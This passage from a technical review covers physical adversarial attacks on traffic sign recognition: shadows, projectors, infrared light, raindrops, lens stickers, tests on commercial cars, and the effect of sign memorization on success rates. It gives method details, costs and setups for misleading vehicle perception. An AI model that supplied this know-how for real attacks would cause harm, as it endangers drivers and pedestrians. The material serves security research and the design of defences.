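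For the physical test, they printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres at angles of up to 15 degrees, and cropped the pictures. GTSRB-CNN, the network used to compute the patches, misclassified 78.3% of them, and the other three networks misclassified between 43.3% and 51.7%. All four had correctly classified the unaltered prints under the same conditions, so poor photographs alone do not explain the errors. The attack succeeded less often at greater distances, and 1.5 metres from an A4 print is equivalent to only about 4 or 5 metres from a full-size sign. A wider ring raised the success rate in digital tests but covered more of the sign.

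Ji and colleagues used four scores to compare how visible their patches and other attacks were. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. FSIM and GMSD compare features such as edges and contours. The fourth score is the average change per pixel. The edge patches had an average SSIM of 0.929, compared with 0.783 for PGD and 0.818 for an attack that imitates shadows. Their average pixel change was 6.3, compared with 10.4 for PGD and 19.1 for the shadow attack.

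But the patch with the highest SSIM, 0.959, was made with the method of Brown and colleagues. In the test by Luo and colleagues, which used different pictures, observers detected this kind of patch in 93.63% of the images. A small patch leaves most of the image untouched, so an average over the whole image stays high however garish the patch is. A high SSIM therefore doesn't show that people would overlook a patch. Ji and colleagues leave tests with human observers to future work.

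### Covering a sign or knocking it down

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would bother with disguised stickers or patterns. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over, none of which requires knowledge of machine learning. A missing sign also defeats every model, in any light and from any distance, whereas a computed pattern may not transfer to the car's network. Carmakers have to design for missing stop signs anyway, because storms also blow signs over.

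Lengyel, Remeli and Szalay (2021) developed 27 patches for German-style signs. In *A collection of easily deployable adversarial traffic sign stickers*, they state that making and applying the patches takes no special knowledge or precision. In their photographs, a printed patch makes a classifier read a 30 km/h limit as 120, while a random patch on the same type of sign has no effect. These patches narrow the gap in effort between using stickers and putting a bag over the sign, but the bag is still simpler and works regardless of which network the car uses.

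A better reply is that a subtler attack may last longer before anyone detects it. Gilmer and colleagues accept this, and add that such an attack may be easier to deny, although they could not find a real system that an attacker could exploit only with changes people can't distinguish from the original. Drivers soon notice a fallen stop sign and can report it, but they have less reason to report an altered sign that they still read correctly. If a road crew removed a bag covering a sign after one day but left a sticker in place for 30, the sticker would fool more cars in total even if it worked on only one in ten.

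This reply is less convincing if an attacker could instead cover one speed limit with a neat picture of another. The altered sign would mislead drivers as well as cars, but drivers might have no reason to doubt it, so it too could stay up for a long time.

Yang and colleagues claim that their shadow-like patterns would be harder for maintenance workers to spot, and Ji and colleagues chose the edge of the sign partly because a patch has to stay up for a long time without attracting attention. Neither these two groups nor Liu and colleagues measured how long an altered sign stays in place. Ji and colleagues plan perception studies that could show whether people notice a patch, but they would also need to find out whether those who notice it would report the sign.

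## Attacks through light, weather and the camera lens

An attacker can also change the light that falls on a sign, the glass in front of the camera or the camera's lens, without touching the sign. A roadside attack can affect every car that passes one sign, while tampering with a lens affects only one car, but at every sign it passes.

### Shadows

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, looked for shadows that make a classifier misread a sign. They modelled a shadow as a triangle and searched for the best positions of its three corners. Their program converts the image to LAB, which separates lightness $L$ from the colour values $A$ and $B$, and multiplies the lightness of every pixel inside the triangle by a factor $k$:

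$$(L,\,A,\,B)\ \rightarrow\ (kL,\,A,\,B)$$

They checked this model on 400 photographs from a public shadow dataset. On average, lightness in the shadows was 0.43 times the lightness outside them, while the colour values changed by 10% or less. At $k$ = 0.43, a pixel with a lightness of 200 out of 255 drops to 86.

The search minimises the probability of the correct class:

$$\min_{V}\ f_{\text{true}}\left(S(x,V,k)\right)$$

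Here $S(x,V,k)$ is the sign image $x$ with a shadow whose corners are $V$. The attacker needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights. Zhong and colleagues first tried to estimate the gradient, but the estimates were unreliable, probably because the corners lie on whole pixels and a pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it. They switched to particle swarm optimisation, in which each particle is a candidate triangle. In every round, the program moves each particle towards its own best triangle so far and towards the best triangle found by the whole swarm. The search ends when the classifier returns a wrong class. If that doesn't happen, the program starts again with new triangles, up to four times.

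The table shows the share of test images that the classifier misread and the average number of queries per successful attack. An image counts as misread if the classifier assigns it any wrong class.

| Lightness factor $k$ | LISA-CNN | Queries | GTSRB-CNN | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (dark shadow) | 100% | 27 | 97.37% | 98 |
| 0.43 (average shadow) | 98.23% | 91 | 90.47% | 127 |
| 0.70 (faint shadow) | 72.71% | 293 | 66.73% | 343 |

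Both networks classified at least 99% of the unaltered images correctly, so ordinary errors explain little of the attack's success. However, Zhong and colleagues removed signs that were already dark or in shadow, so the success rates apply only to well-lit signs. Shadows with more complicated shapes worked slightly better. A nine-sided shadow made GTSRB-CNN misclassify 97.59% of images, but it would look less natural and be harder to cast.

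To attack a real sign, they applied expectation over transformation (EOT) with random changes in size, brightness, perspective and $k$. They then ran a second search to make the classifier give the same wrong answer as often as possible. Outdoors, they held a piece of cardboard in the sunlight so that its shadow fell on a US "speed limit 25" sign, and moved a camera towards the sign. The classifier misread all 220 frames, 95.91% of them as "speed limit 35", so a vote over several frames would not have corrected the error. But the test covered only one sign in one video, and a person drew the box around the sign in every frame. In a dark stairwell, with a flashlight in place of the sun, the classifier misread 95% to 100% of the frames for each of four speed limit signs.

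The attacker must find a place near the sign where a board can block the sun, and measure $k$ there beforehand by casting a trial shadow. The shadow then moves with the sun, which crosses about a quarter of a degree of sky each minute. In that time, the shadow of an edge one metre from the sign shifts by at least 4 millimetres. Zhong and colleagues proposed using this movement to schedule an attack for a busy hour. They simulated a board one metre in front of eight German speed limit signs and set the attack for 8:30 in the morning. It worked for dozens of seconds to several minutes, depending on the sign. The classifier misread a 30 km/h sign from 8:28:07 to 8:30:52, first as 80 and then as 20. They suggest that a fixed board would have the same effect on later days if the weather held.

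The shadow attack needs one strong light source to cast a distinct shadow, so it fails in cloudy weather or when several lamps shine from different directions. An attacker also can't choose in advance which wrong class the classifier will output. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because shadows change an image in too few ways.

As a defence, they retrained both networks with a random shadow on every training image. This is weaker than ordinary adversarial training but takes less computation, because it doesn't search for the worst shadow on each image in every round. The attack's success rate fell from about 98% to 59% on LISA-CNN and from about 90% to 74% on GTSRB-CNN, and successful attacks took about four to nine times as many queries. Accuracy on unaltered signs fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

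### A projector at the roadside

A projector can add coloured patterns to a sign, whereas a shadow can only darken it. In *SLAP* (short for "short-lived adversarial perturbations"), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) aimed an office projector at a real stop sign to make networks miss it. The attacker can switch the pattern on for one car and then off, leaving nothing on the sign.

The colour that reaches the camera depends on the projector, the surface, the daylight and the camera's exposure. A red surface under coloured light mostly still looks red, so the attacker has fewer colours to work with than a printer offers. Lovisotto and colleagues measured what was possible instead of calculating it. They projected 27 plain colours onto the sign one after another, filmed the results and trained a small neural network to predict how any projected colour would look on each part of the sign.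 Recording the video took less than two minutes. They then computed the projected picture $w$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,m}\ J\left(f\left(t+m\cdot P(x,w)\right)\right)+\lambda\,\|P(x,w)-x\|_p+\mathrm{TV}(w)$$

$P(x,w)$ is the predicted appearance of the sign $x$ under the projection. The program places it on a road background $t$ with a random position, size and angle $m$, and $J$ is the probability that the network $f$ assigns to "stop sign". The other terms limit the visible change and favour smooth patterns. The projection is a grid of 25 by 25 coloured cells, coarse enough to remain visible at a distance.

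Lovisotto and colleagues put the projector 2 metres from the sign and filmed the sign from 1 to 12 metres away, at angles of up to 30 degrees, under different levels of room light. The table shows the share of frames in which each network failed to report a stop sign, for projections computed using that network. Mask R-CNN is an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object.

| Network | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
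|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100% | 96.5% | 17.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 57.5% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 99.9% | 48.0% | 7.2% |

Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat higher rates for the two classifiers, such as 69% for LISA-CNN at 600 lux, without explaining the difference. Both sets of figures show the same trend. The paper puts light levels at about 400 lux at sunrise or sunset on a clear day and about 18,000 on a sunny day. At 600 lux, a thirtieth of the sunny-day level, the attack had mostly failed against three of the four networks, so it is suited mainly to dusk or very dark overcast days.

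Lovisotto and colleagues also tested their projections on a private road shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux. A car with its headlights on approached the stop sign at 10 to 15 km/h while a phone inside filmed the sign from 18 metres down to about 7. The two classifiers failed to identify the sign in any frame, and YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN missed it in more than 77% of frames. The team had computed the projections indoors and reused them unchanged, so an attacker could prepare a set for different light levels.

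The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the sign and a place to put the projector. In the road test, the projector stood about two metres from the sign. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated from the specifications of more powerful projectors that one costing $3,200 would work from 7.5 metres and one costing $44,379 from 13 metres, but they did not test either. They expect high-beam headlights to weaken the projected pattern.

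How well the attack transferred to other models also depended on the light. The projection computed on YOLOv3 hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 73.4% of frames at 120 lux, but in only 3.6% at 300 lux. The same projection never fooled GTSRB-CNN at 120 lux.

At 120 lux, adversarial training with FGSM cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.06% on LISA-CNN and from 99.96% to 20.23% on GTSRB-CNN, while accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than half a percentage point. But Lovisotto and colleagues tested the defended networks only with projections computed on the undefended ones. An attacker who computed a new projection on the defended network would be a much harder test. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes a program that repairs images of signs covered with light patches before the classifier receives them. It improved accuracy by an average of 54.8% across three models.

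### Ordinary lamps and infrared light

Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) addressed weaknesses of shadow and projector attacks in *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous*. They simulated sunlight, headlights and flashlights, and used queries to find lighting that causes errors. The attack needs no artificial-looking pattern, and it worked on all the real signs they tested. Adversarial training on the simulated images made the models more robust.

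The attack in *Invisible Reflections* (2024) uses an infrared laser, so a driver sees nothing unusual on the sign. People can see wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres, but the sensors in typical vehicle cameras also respond to near-infrared light from 780 to 1,000 nanometres. According to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), a camera records this light as red, purple or magenta. The laser attack depends on a sensor without an infrared filter, so a suitable filter should stop it. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer and colleagues made infrared attacks cheaper by replacing the laser with a flashlight shining through a printed transparent film. The equipment cost less than $50 and took tens of seconds to set up.

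### Raindrops

Raindrops on a lens or a pane of glass blur and distort whatever is behind them. In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained a GAN to add realistic drops to clean pictures, using 1,119 pairs of photographs taken with and without real drops. As with PS-GAN, they included a classifier in the training. They pushed its loss towards 2, at which the correct class has a probability of about 14%. A higher target loss fooled networks more often but made the drops look less like water.

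To attack a particular image, the program uses the gradient to adjust the 64 numbers that control the generated drops until the classifier makes a mistake. An attacker without the classifier's weights can instead try several random sets of numbers. The generated drops fooled a ResNet18 classifier on 66.6% of GTSRB images and another on 72.6% of TT100K images.

Liu and colleagues tested these generated drops only digitally. Their physical experiment used real water sprayed at random onto a sheet of glass. They showed the sign images on a screen, held the glass in front of a camera, and moved and turned it for five seconds per image. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier misread at least one frame. Real drops succeeded on 59% of GTSRB images and 54% of TT100K images.

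This is a very lenient measure. At 30 frames per second, a single error in 150 frames would count as a success, although any system that compares neighbouring frames would ignore it. The classifier also had low confidence in some of its wrong answers, such as when it took a crosswalk sign for "no right turn" with only 22.3% confidence. Liu and colleagues report no test with dry glass, so filming a screen may have caused some of the errors by itself.

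Retraining with generated water drops reduced the success rate of real drops from 59% to 37% on GTSRB and from 54% to 27% on TT100K. It also raised accuracy on clean signs from 97.52% to 98.99% on GTSRB and from 98.11% to 99.67% on TT100K. Generated drops are therefore better supported as training data than as an attack. An attacker who sprayed water on a windscreen could not control where the drops landed, and a wiper or dry weather would soon remove them.

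### Stickers on the lens

An attacker can control the pattern on the glass by printing it. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019), the attacker sticks a transparent film with a few small coloured dots over the lens. The dots are too close to the camera to be in focus, so each appears as a faint, blurred spot. Li and colleagues modelled this by mixing the colour $\gamma$ of the dot into each pixel $x$:

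$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\gamma$$

The opacity $\alpha$ is highest at the centre of the spot and falls towards its edge. Where the opacity is 0.3, a spot of brightness 0.2 changes a pixel's brightness from 0.8 to 0.62.

The optics prevent the attacker from making the fine patterns used in other attacks, because below a certain size, a smaller printed dot produces a fainter spot, not a smaller one. Li and colleagues printed and photographed 50 dots, then fixed the dot size and opacity in their model to match the photographs. The program chose only the position and colour of each dot. It tried ten colours at every point of a 45 by 45 grid, kept the best combination and went on to the next dot.

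"Adversarial Camera Stickers" (2019) describes an attack on ResNet-50 that uses full access to the network's weights. ResNet-50 is a general classifier trained on ImageNet, which has a single "street sign" class. A sticker with six dots, placed on the camera lens, was designed to make the network classify a street sign as a "guitar pick". In a 1,000-frame video of a stop sign, the network answered "guitar pick" in 605 frames, "street sign" in 194 and something else in 201. The paper reports no result for the same video without the sticker. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the network recognised only 64% of street signs without an attack.

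A detector is a harder target because it can report many objects at once, and an attacker who blinds it completely may give the attack away. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues therefore tried to hide stop signs while leaving other objects visible. Their pattern consists of eight blurred ovals, computed on YOLOv5 by minimising

$$0.74\,\ell_{\text{stop}}+0.15\,\ell_{\text{box}}+0.10\,\ell_{\text{others}}+0.01\,\ell_{\text{print}}$$

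$\ell_{\text{stop}}$ is the confidence that a stop sign is present, and $\ell_{\text{box}}$ is the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. $\ell_{\text{others}}$ measures how much the patch changes the confidence for seven other classes, such as people and cars, and $\ell_{\text{print}}$ is a non-printability score like the one in RP2. The patch was computed on street photographs from two datasets and tested on LISA, so that it could not depend on particular signs.

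For the physical test, the researchers printed the patch on transparent film, stuck it to a webcam and pointed the webcam at a computer screen playing the LISA videos. The table shows the share of objects that YOLOv5 missed, out of those it had detected without the film.

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Computed patch | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
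| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Random ovals on the lens hid a fifth of both stop signs and other objects. The computed patch hid roughly twice that share of stop signs and about the same share of other objects, so about half of its effect on stop signs may come simply from having spots on the lens. The patch did not hide the sign for the car's whole approach, but in most scenes YOLOv5 detected it so late that the car would have little time to react.

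Zolfi and colleagues also put coloured film on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With cyan film, the car displayed a red traffic light as green, and with red film it did not detect a stop sign. They used plain films rather than the computed patch, and in the webcam test plain films also hid more than 80% of the other objects. The Tesla experiment shows that colour on the lens can mislead a commercial system, but not that an attacker can selectively hide stop signs from it.

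An attacker needs direct access to the victim's camera, which Zolfi and colleagues suggest could be gained somewhere in the supply chain. The attack in *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) does not need the model's weights but still requires access to the lens. Once in place, the effect lasts day and night, on any road, until someone cleans or inspects the camera. That permanence also makes it easier to detect, because the same spots appear in the same place in every frame. Zolfi and colleagues recommend research into anomaly detection and active sensor checks.

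### When a shadow is an attack

A tree can cast the same triangular shadow on a sign as a piece of cardboard, and the classifier will make the same mistake, though a person would still read the sign correctly. The shadow is an attack only if somebody chose it for its effect on the classifier. Otherwise the mistake is an ordinary robustness failure, which carmakers have to deal with even if no attacker exists.

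An experiment can measure how much the deliberate choice adds, even though the picture can't show anyone's intentions. *AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) did this for simulated raindrops on general photographs. In its example, randomly placed drops lowered a classifier's accuracy by 3 percentage points, another arrangement by 23 and the arrangement selected by the search by 60, so nearly all of the damage came from the choice of positions. Nobody chose where the drops went in the real-water experiment of Liu and colleagues, so it is a robustness test, although they call its result an attack success rate.

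Zhong and colleagues don't report how often a random triangular shadow fools their networks. Their search needed an average of 91 queries on LISA-CNN, which suggests that most shadows are harmless, though a few difficult images could account for much of that average. Natural shadows also move across a sign all day, so even a rare position that fools a network will sometimes occur by chance.

Their defence, training on random shadows, is a sensible remedy for ordinary failures, but a deliberate search still found a shadow that fooled the network for most images. A carmaker could therefore test a network on thousands of natural shadows and find few errors, yet an attacker could still fool it.

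These attacks could make the cause of an accident hard to establish. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) proposes sticking a leaf to the sign because it would look as if it had blown there, giving the attacker "plausible deniability". A shadow could also pass as natural, unless investigators find the board that cast it or notice that nothing nearby could have produced its shape. Li and colleagues expect people to dismiss the spots from a lens sticker as dust. A computed pattern of coloured light on a stop sign would not look accidental, but the attacker can switch it off before anyone comes to look.

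## What counts as success in the real world

Most published success rates give the percentage of images or video frames that a research network got wrong. Only a few experiments have measured the outcomes that matter on the road, which are whether the car displays the right speed limit and whether it stops at stop lines.

### Five kinds of test

The table orders tests of traffic sign attacks roughly by how much of the real situation they include, from least to most.

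| Test | What the researchers count | What is still missing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated transformations | Computed views of an image file | Printer, camera and daylight | Woitschek and Schneider |
| Printed sign in front of a camera | Photographs from chosen positions | A moving car | Ji and colleagues |
| Drive-by video | Frames recorded from a moving car | The carmaker's network and software | Sitawarin and colleagues |
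| The car's own display | Passes on which the car shows a wrong sign or none | Any effect on the driving | *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* |
| The car's driving | Runs in which the car breaks a rule or brakes without cause | A real car, in the tests so far | *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* |

A good result in one kind of test often does not hold in the next, as Pavlitska and colleagues found with CNN-STN trained on LISA when they printed their altered stop signs.

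Tests of driving are more realistic than tests of the display in some respects but not all. Researchers have run the driving tests in simulators with research detectors, so these tests include tracking and braking but not a carmaker's network. A real Tesla did stop for a digital billboard, but the billboard showed a correctly drawn stop sign.

### A commercial car on a test track

In 2019, Morgulis and colleagues at the car electronics company Harman published what they call the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. They wanted to alter speed limit signs so that an unknown car would read them as other speed limits.

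Morgulis and colleagues adapted the method of Sitawarin and colleagues, which averages over a fixed set of random views. Their program instead drew 32 new views at each of 3,000 steps, or 96,000 in total. It also penalised colour, as Pavlitska and colleagues did in their 2024 attack, because a coloured blotch stands out among black digits on a white background. The penalty was so heavy that the program could in effect use only grey. Morgulis and colleagues suggest that people might mistake the result for wear or sun damage.

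The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their signs to fool the car, so they screened about 1,500 candidates before printing any. They displayed the signs on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees. They then ran the photographs through a second classifier, which they had not used to compute the signs. They couldn't use the car for screening because its system worked only while the car was moving. About 100 signs passed, meaning the second classifier misread them in more than 90% of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly. From these, the researchers chose a smaller set by hand, partly by how visible the changes were, and printed it at full size.

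They put altered and ordinary signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove a car past them for several laps, at 30 to 70 km/h and in changing light. They read the system's output from the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic units. The car reacted in four different ways:

| Reaction to an altered sign | Counted as |
|---|---|
| The original speed limit | Failure |
| The speed limit that the attackers had chosen | Success |
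| No reaction | Failure |
| The system froze for about a minute | Success |

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The text doesn't give the make of the car or the number of signs printed. Only about 100 of the 1,500 candidates passed the screening, so at most about 40, or less than 3%, fooled the car. Some of the rejected signs might also have worked, though the figure fits the researchers' low expectations. An attacker who needs only one working sign may accept such odds if he has a similar car to test on. Without such a car, he would have to guess which sign to use.

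Studies also differ on whether a missing reaction counts as a success. Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a failure because a car can reasonably ignore an adversarial sign. Jia and colleagues counted a blank display as a success, even when they had designed the sign to be misread. The same response from a car would therefore lower the success rate in the first study and raise it in the second.

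### A simulated car at a stop sign

Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, asked in 2023 whether hiding a stop sign from a detector would make an automated car run the sign. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* covers five pairings of attack and detector: the RP2 stickers on YOLOv2, the stickers of Zhao and colleagues on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and the attack of Jia and colleagues on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. None of the three attacks had public code. Wang and colleagues rebuilt two and, for the third, used sign images that Zhao and colleagues supplied.

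One team printed each stop sign at full size, set it up beside a road and filmed it while moving in the direction of travel, from 45 metres away to 4. Earlier teams had generally moved straight towards the sign, which a car in its lane doesn't do. The team divided the approach into nine stretches, most of them five metres long, and measured how often the detector missed the sign in each, using at least 400 frames per stretch.

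The researchers then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The simulator supplied the sign's position in every frame as a detection. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of real frames at some distance, a program randomly deleted 60% of the detections at that distance. The rest of the car's software was a standard object tracker, route planning from Baidu's Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system.

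The attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, depending on the pairing, and about 45% on average. The car still stopped at the line in all ten runs at every speed.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next. With Apollo's settings, the tracker starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so an attacker has to make the tracker drop the sign before that point. But between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the sign bearing Zhao and colleagues' stickers in 90.4% of frames. If each frame has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance of missing any given six frames in a row is less than one in a million.

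Both that calculation and the simulation treated the frames as independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real misses probably come in runs, and the attacks may therefore be somewhat more dangerous on the road than in the simulator.

The 71.2% for the RP2 stickers is also misleading because YOLOv2 didn't detect even the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, yet Wang and colleagues credited the attack with nearly perfect success at those distances. Over the four stretches within 20 metres, the stickers hid the sign in only 35% of frames on average. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The stickers made a real difference only within 10 metres, which is roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 25 mph.

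The finding of no violations also depends on how hard the car brakes. The main test's stopping distances correspond to hard braking, at about 6 m/s². Wang and colleagues repeated the 35 mph test of Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLOv5, but with gentler braking. At 3.4 m/s², the stopping distance rises from about 20 metres to 36. The car then crossed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system, compared with 0% for both under hard braking. They don't report how often the car stopped for an unaltered sign under gentler braking, so the attack may not explain every violation.

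### Designing an attack around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. Earlier programs gave every size of sign the same weight when they averaged over random views, but an approaching car doesn't record all sizes equally often. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = Lf/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length. For a car at constant speed $v$ with a camera that takes $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames $F$ recorded per unit of apparent width is

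$$\frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

The car therefore records four times as many frames in which the sign is about 30 pixels wide as in which it is about 60, and the new program weights the sizes accordingly. It also leaves out distances shorter than the stopping distance, where it is too late to brake, and distances so long that the detector can't find even an unaltered sign.

| Attack | Frames hidden, original | Frames hidden, redesigned | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
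|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| Jia and colleagues on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| Jia and colleagues on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

The share of hidden frames rose by only about 17 to 21 percentage points, while violations went from occurring in no runs to occurring in most of them. The redesigned attacks hid the sign at the distances where the car had to detect it. Higher speeds helped the attacker, because a faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, where it is easier to hide. The 10% result at 25 mph also required an extra term that favours smooth patterns.

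The table has gaps because Wang and colleagues kept only the speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. This conflicts with their earlier results, in which the car always stopped at all three speeds with every detector. The redesigned attacks also assume full access to the detector's weights. Even so, the 2023 study shows only that the published hiding attacks were designed around the wrong measure, not that such attacks can't affect driving.

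### Three attacks on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang and colleagues tested the same three attacks on four real cars, all recent models that they borrowed or rented. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models, including a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry, without saying which four they used. The car labeled C1 displays stop signs but not speed limits, C2 displays both, and C3 and C4 display only speed limits.

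Wang and colleagues computed the stickers on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The three attacks and two surrogates gave six patterns for a US stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed limit sign. They tested C2 with both kinds of sign and the other cars with one each, for 30 combinations.

The researchers set up the signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove past each one three times at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons. They judged each pass by what the driver needed to see. An attack on a speed limit sign counted as successful if the car didn't show the limit when it passed the sign. An attack on a stop sign counted as successful if the car never showed the sign before passing it. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs on every pass.

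| Car and sign | Patterns tested | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 6 | 0 |
| C2, stop sign | 6 | 2 |
| C2, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C3, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C4, speed limit | 6 | 0 |

The two successful patterns, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and the attack of Zhao and colleagues computed on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 on all three passes. The other 28 failed on every pass, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the three attacks transferred to other models at rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%.

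The two averages don't measure quite the same thing, because the original papers mostly counted frames and Wang and colleagues counted whole passes. But the order of the attacks also changed. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest transfer rate in the original papers but failed on all four cars. It had worked on the one car in their own test, but they confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each sign only once. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate but was one of the two attacks that succeeded.

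Wang and colleagues calculate that the overall rate is statistically significant, but the 30 combinations aren't independent. Two of the six patterns reliably defeated one of the five functions they tested. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the commercial systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of them, so it is weak evidence of how many cars would behave the same way.

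### What a car remembers

Wang and colleagues investigated why so few attacks worked and found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears. They parked each car, displayed an ordinary sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did.

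Ordinary tracking keeps an object in memory for about three seconds at most. These cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. It makes sense because a speed limit begins to apply when the car passes the sign.

Memorization makes hiding attacks harder, because the attacker must prevent every detection that could put the sign into memory. It also makes appearing attacks easier, since a single such detection of the false sign is enough.

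Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. Suppose the detector can recognise an unaltered sign from a distance $d$, the car travels at speed $v$ and it needs a time $t$ to memorize a sign. The car covers $vt$ metres in that time, so the approach contains $m = d/(vt)$ segments in which it could memorize the sign. If a hiding attack succeeds in segment $j$ with probability $f^j$, and the segments are independent, it succeeds in all of them with probability

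$$f^1 \times f^2 \times \dots \times f^m$$

Researchers usually measure success over stretches of fixed length, such as five metres, instead of segments of length $vt$. With $n$ stretches of equal length, each contains $m/n$ segments, so its success rate enters the product $m/n$ times. This gives the system-level rate for hiding attacks:

$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_{HA}^i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

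For an appearing attack, the probability of failing in one segment is 1 minus its success rate. The attack fails overall only if it fails in every segment, so the rate is

$$\mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_{AA}^i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

If a car's approach is divided into five segments and an attack succeeds in half the frames of each, an ordinary average gives a 50% success rate for both hiding and appearing attacks. With memorization, a hiding attack must succeed in all five segments, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. An appearing attack has to succeed in at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%.

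These numbers are correct only if misses in different segments are independent. If a network that misses the sign in one segment also tends to miss it in the next, both rates move back towards 50%. The formulas also use the share of fooled frames as the probability of fooling the car for a whole segment. That is reasonable if a segment lasts a single frame, but a one-second segment contains perhaps 20. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those frames the car needs to recognize the sign.

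### The old attacks rescored

Wang and colleagues applied SysHA to their versions of the three hiding attacks on stop signs, testing each attack on the network they had used to compute it. They measured the attacks outdoors over the last 30 metres and averaged the formula's results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memorization times from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack | Average share of frames | Weakest five-metre stretch | SysHA |
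|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0%, at 5 to 10 metres | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao and colleagues) | 87.1% | 56.6%, at 5 to 10 metres | 45.1% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia and colleagues) | 47.5% | 3.1%, at 15 to 20 metres | 5.2% |

Under SysHA, a low success rate over one range of distances can ruin a hiding attack's score, whatever happens elsewhere. SysHA is also less inflated than the ordinary average by distances at which the detector misses even an unaltered sign. The values for RP2 match those from 2023, when YOLOv2 couldn't detect an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Counting those distances as successes raises the average from 35% to 56.8% but hardly changes SysHA, because multiplying by a rate of 100% has no effect.

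The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact values, because each value is an average over very different cases. For RP2 at 30 mph, for example, the formula gives about 15% if the car needs one second to memorize a sign, but about 2% if it needs half a second.

The result for Jia and colleagues' attack also depends on which reproduction is used. Wang and colleagues describe the frame averages as similar to those in the original papers, but Jia and colleagues had reported 98.8%, using a different traffic sign. The group's version of this attack never hid a stop sign from YOLOv5 between 5 and 10 metres in the 2023 study, but did so in 57.1% of frames in the 2025 study. With the 2023 figures, SysHA would be zero.

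The new measures can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the network used to compute it, the hiding attack of Zhao and colleagues fooled about three times as large a share of frames as their appearing attack. With memorization, the hiding attack scores 45.1% and the appearing attack 87.6%. Wang and colleagues also added the nested pattern of Zhao and colleagues to an RP2 appearing attack. The share of successful frames rose from under 70% to over 80%, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, so a simpler false sign would have done almost as well on a car with memorization.

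### Does memory explain the failures?

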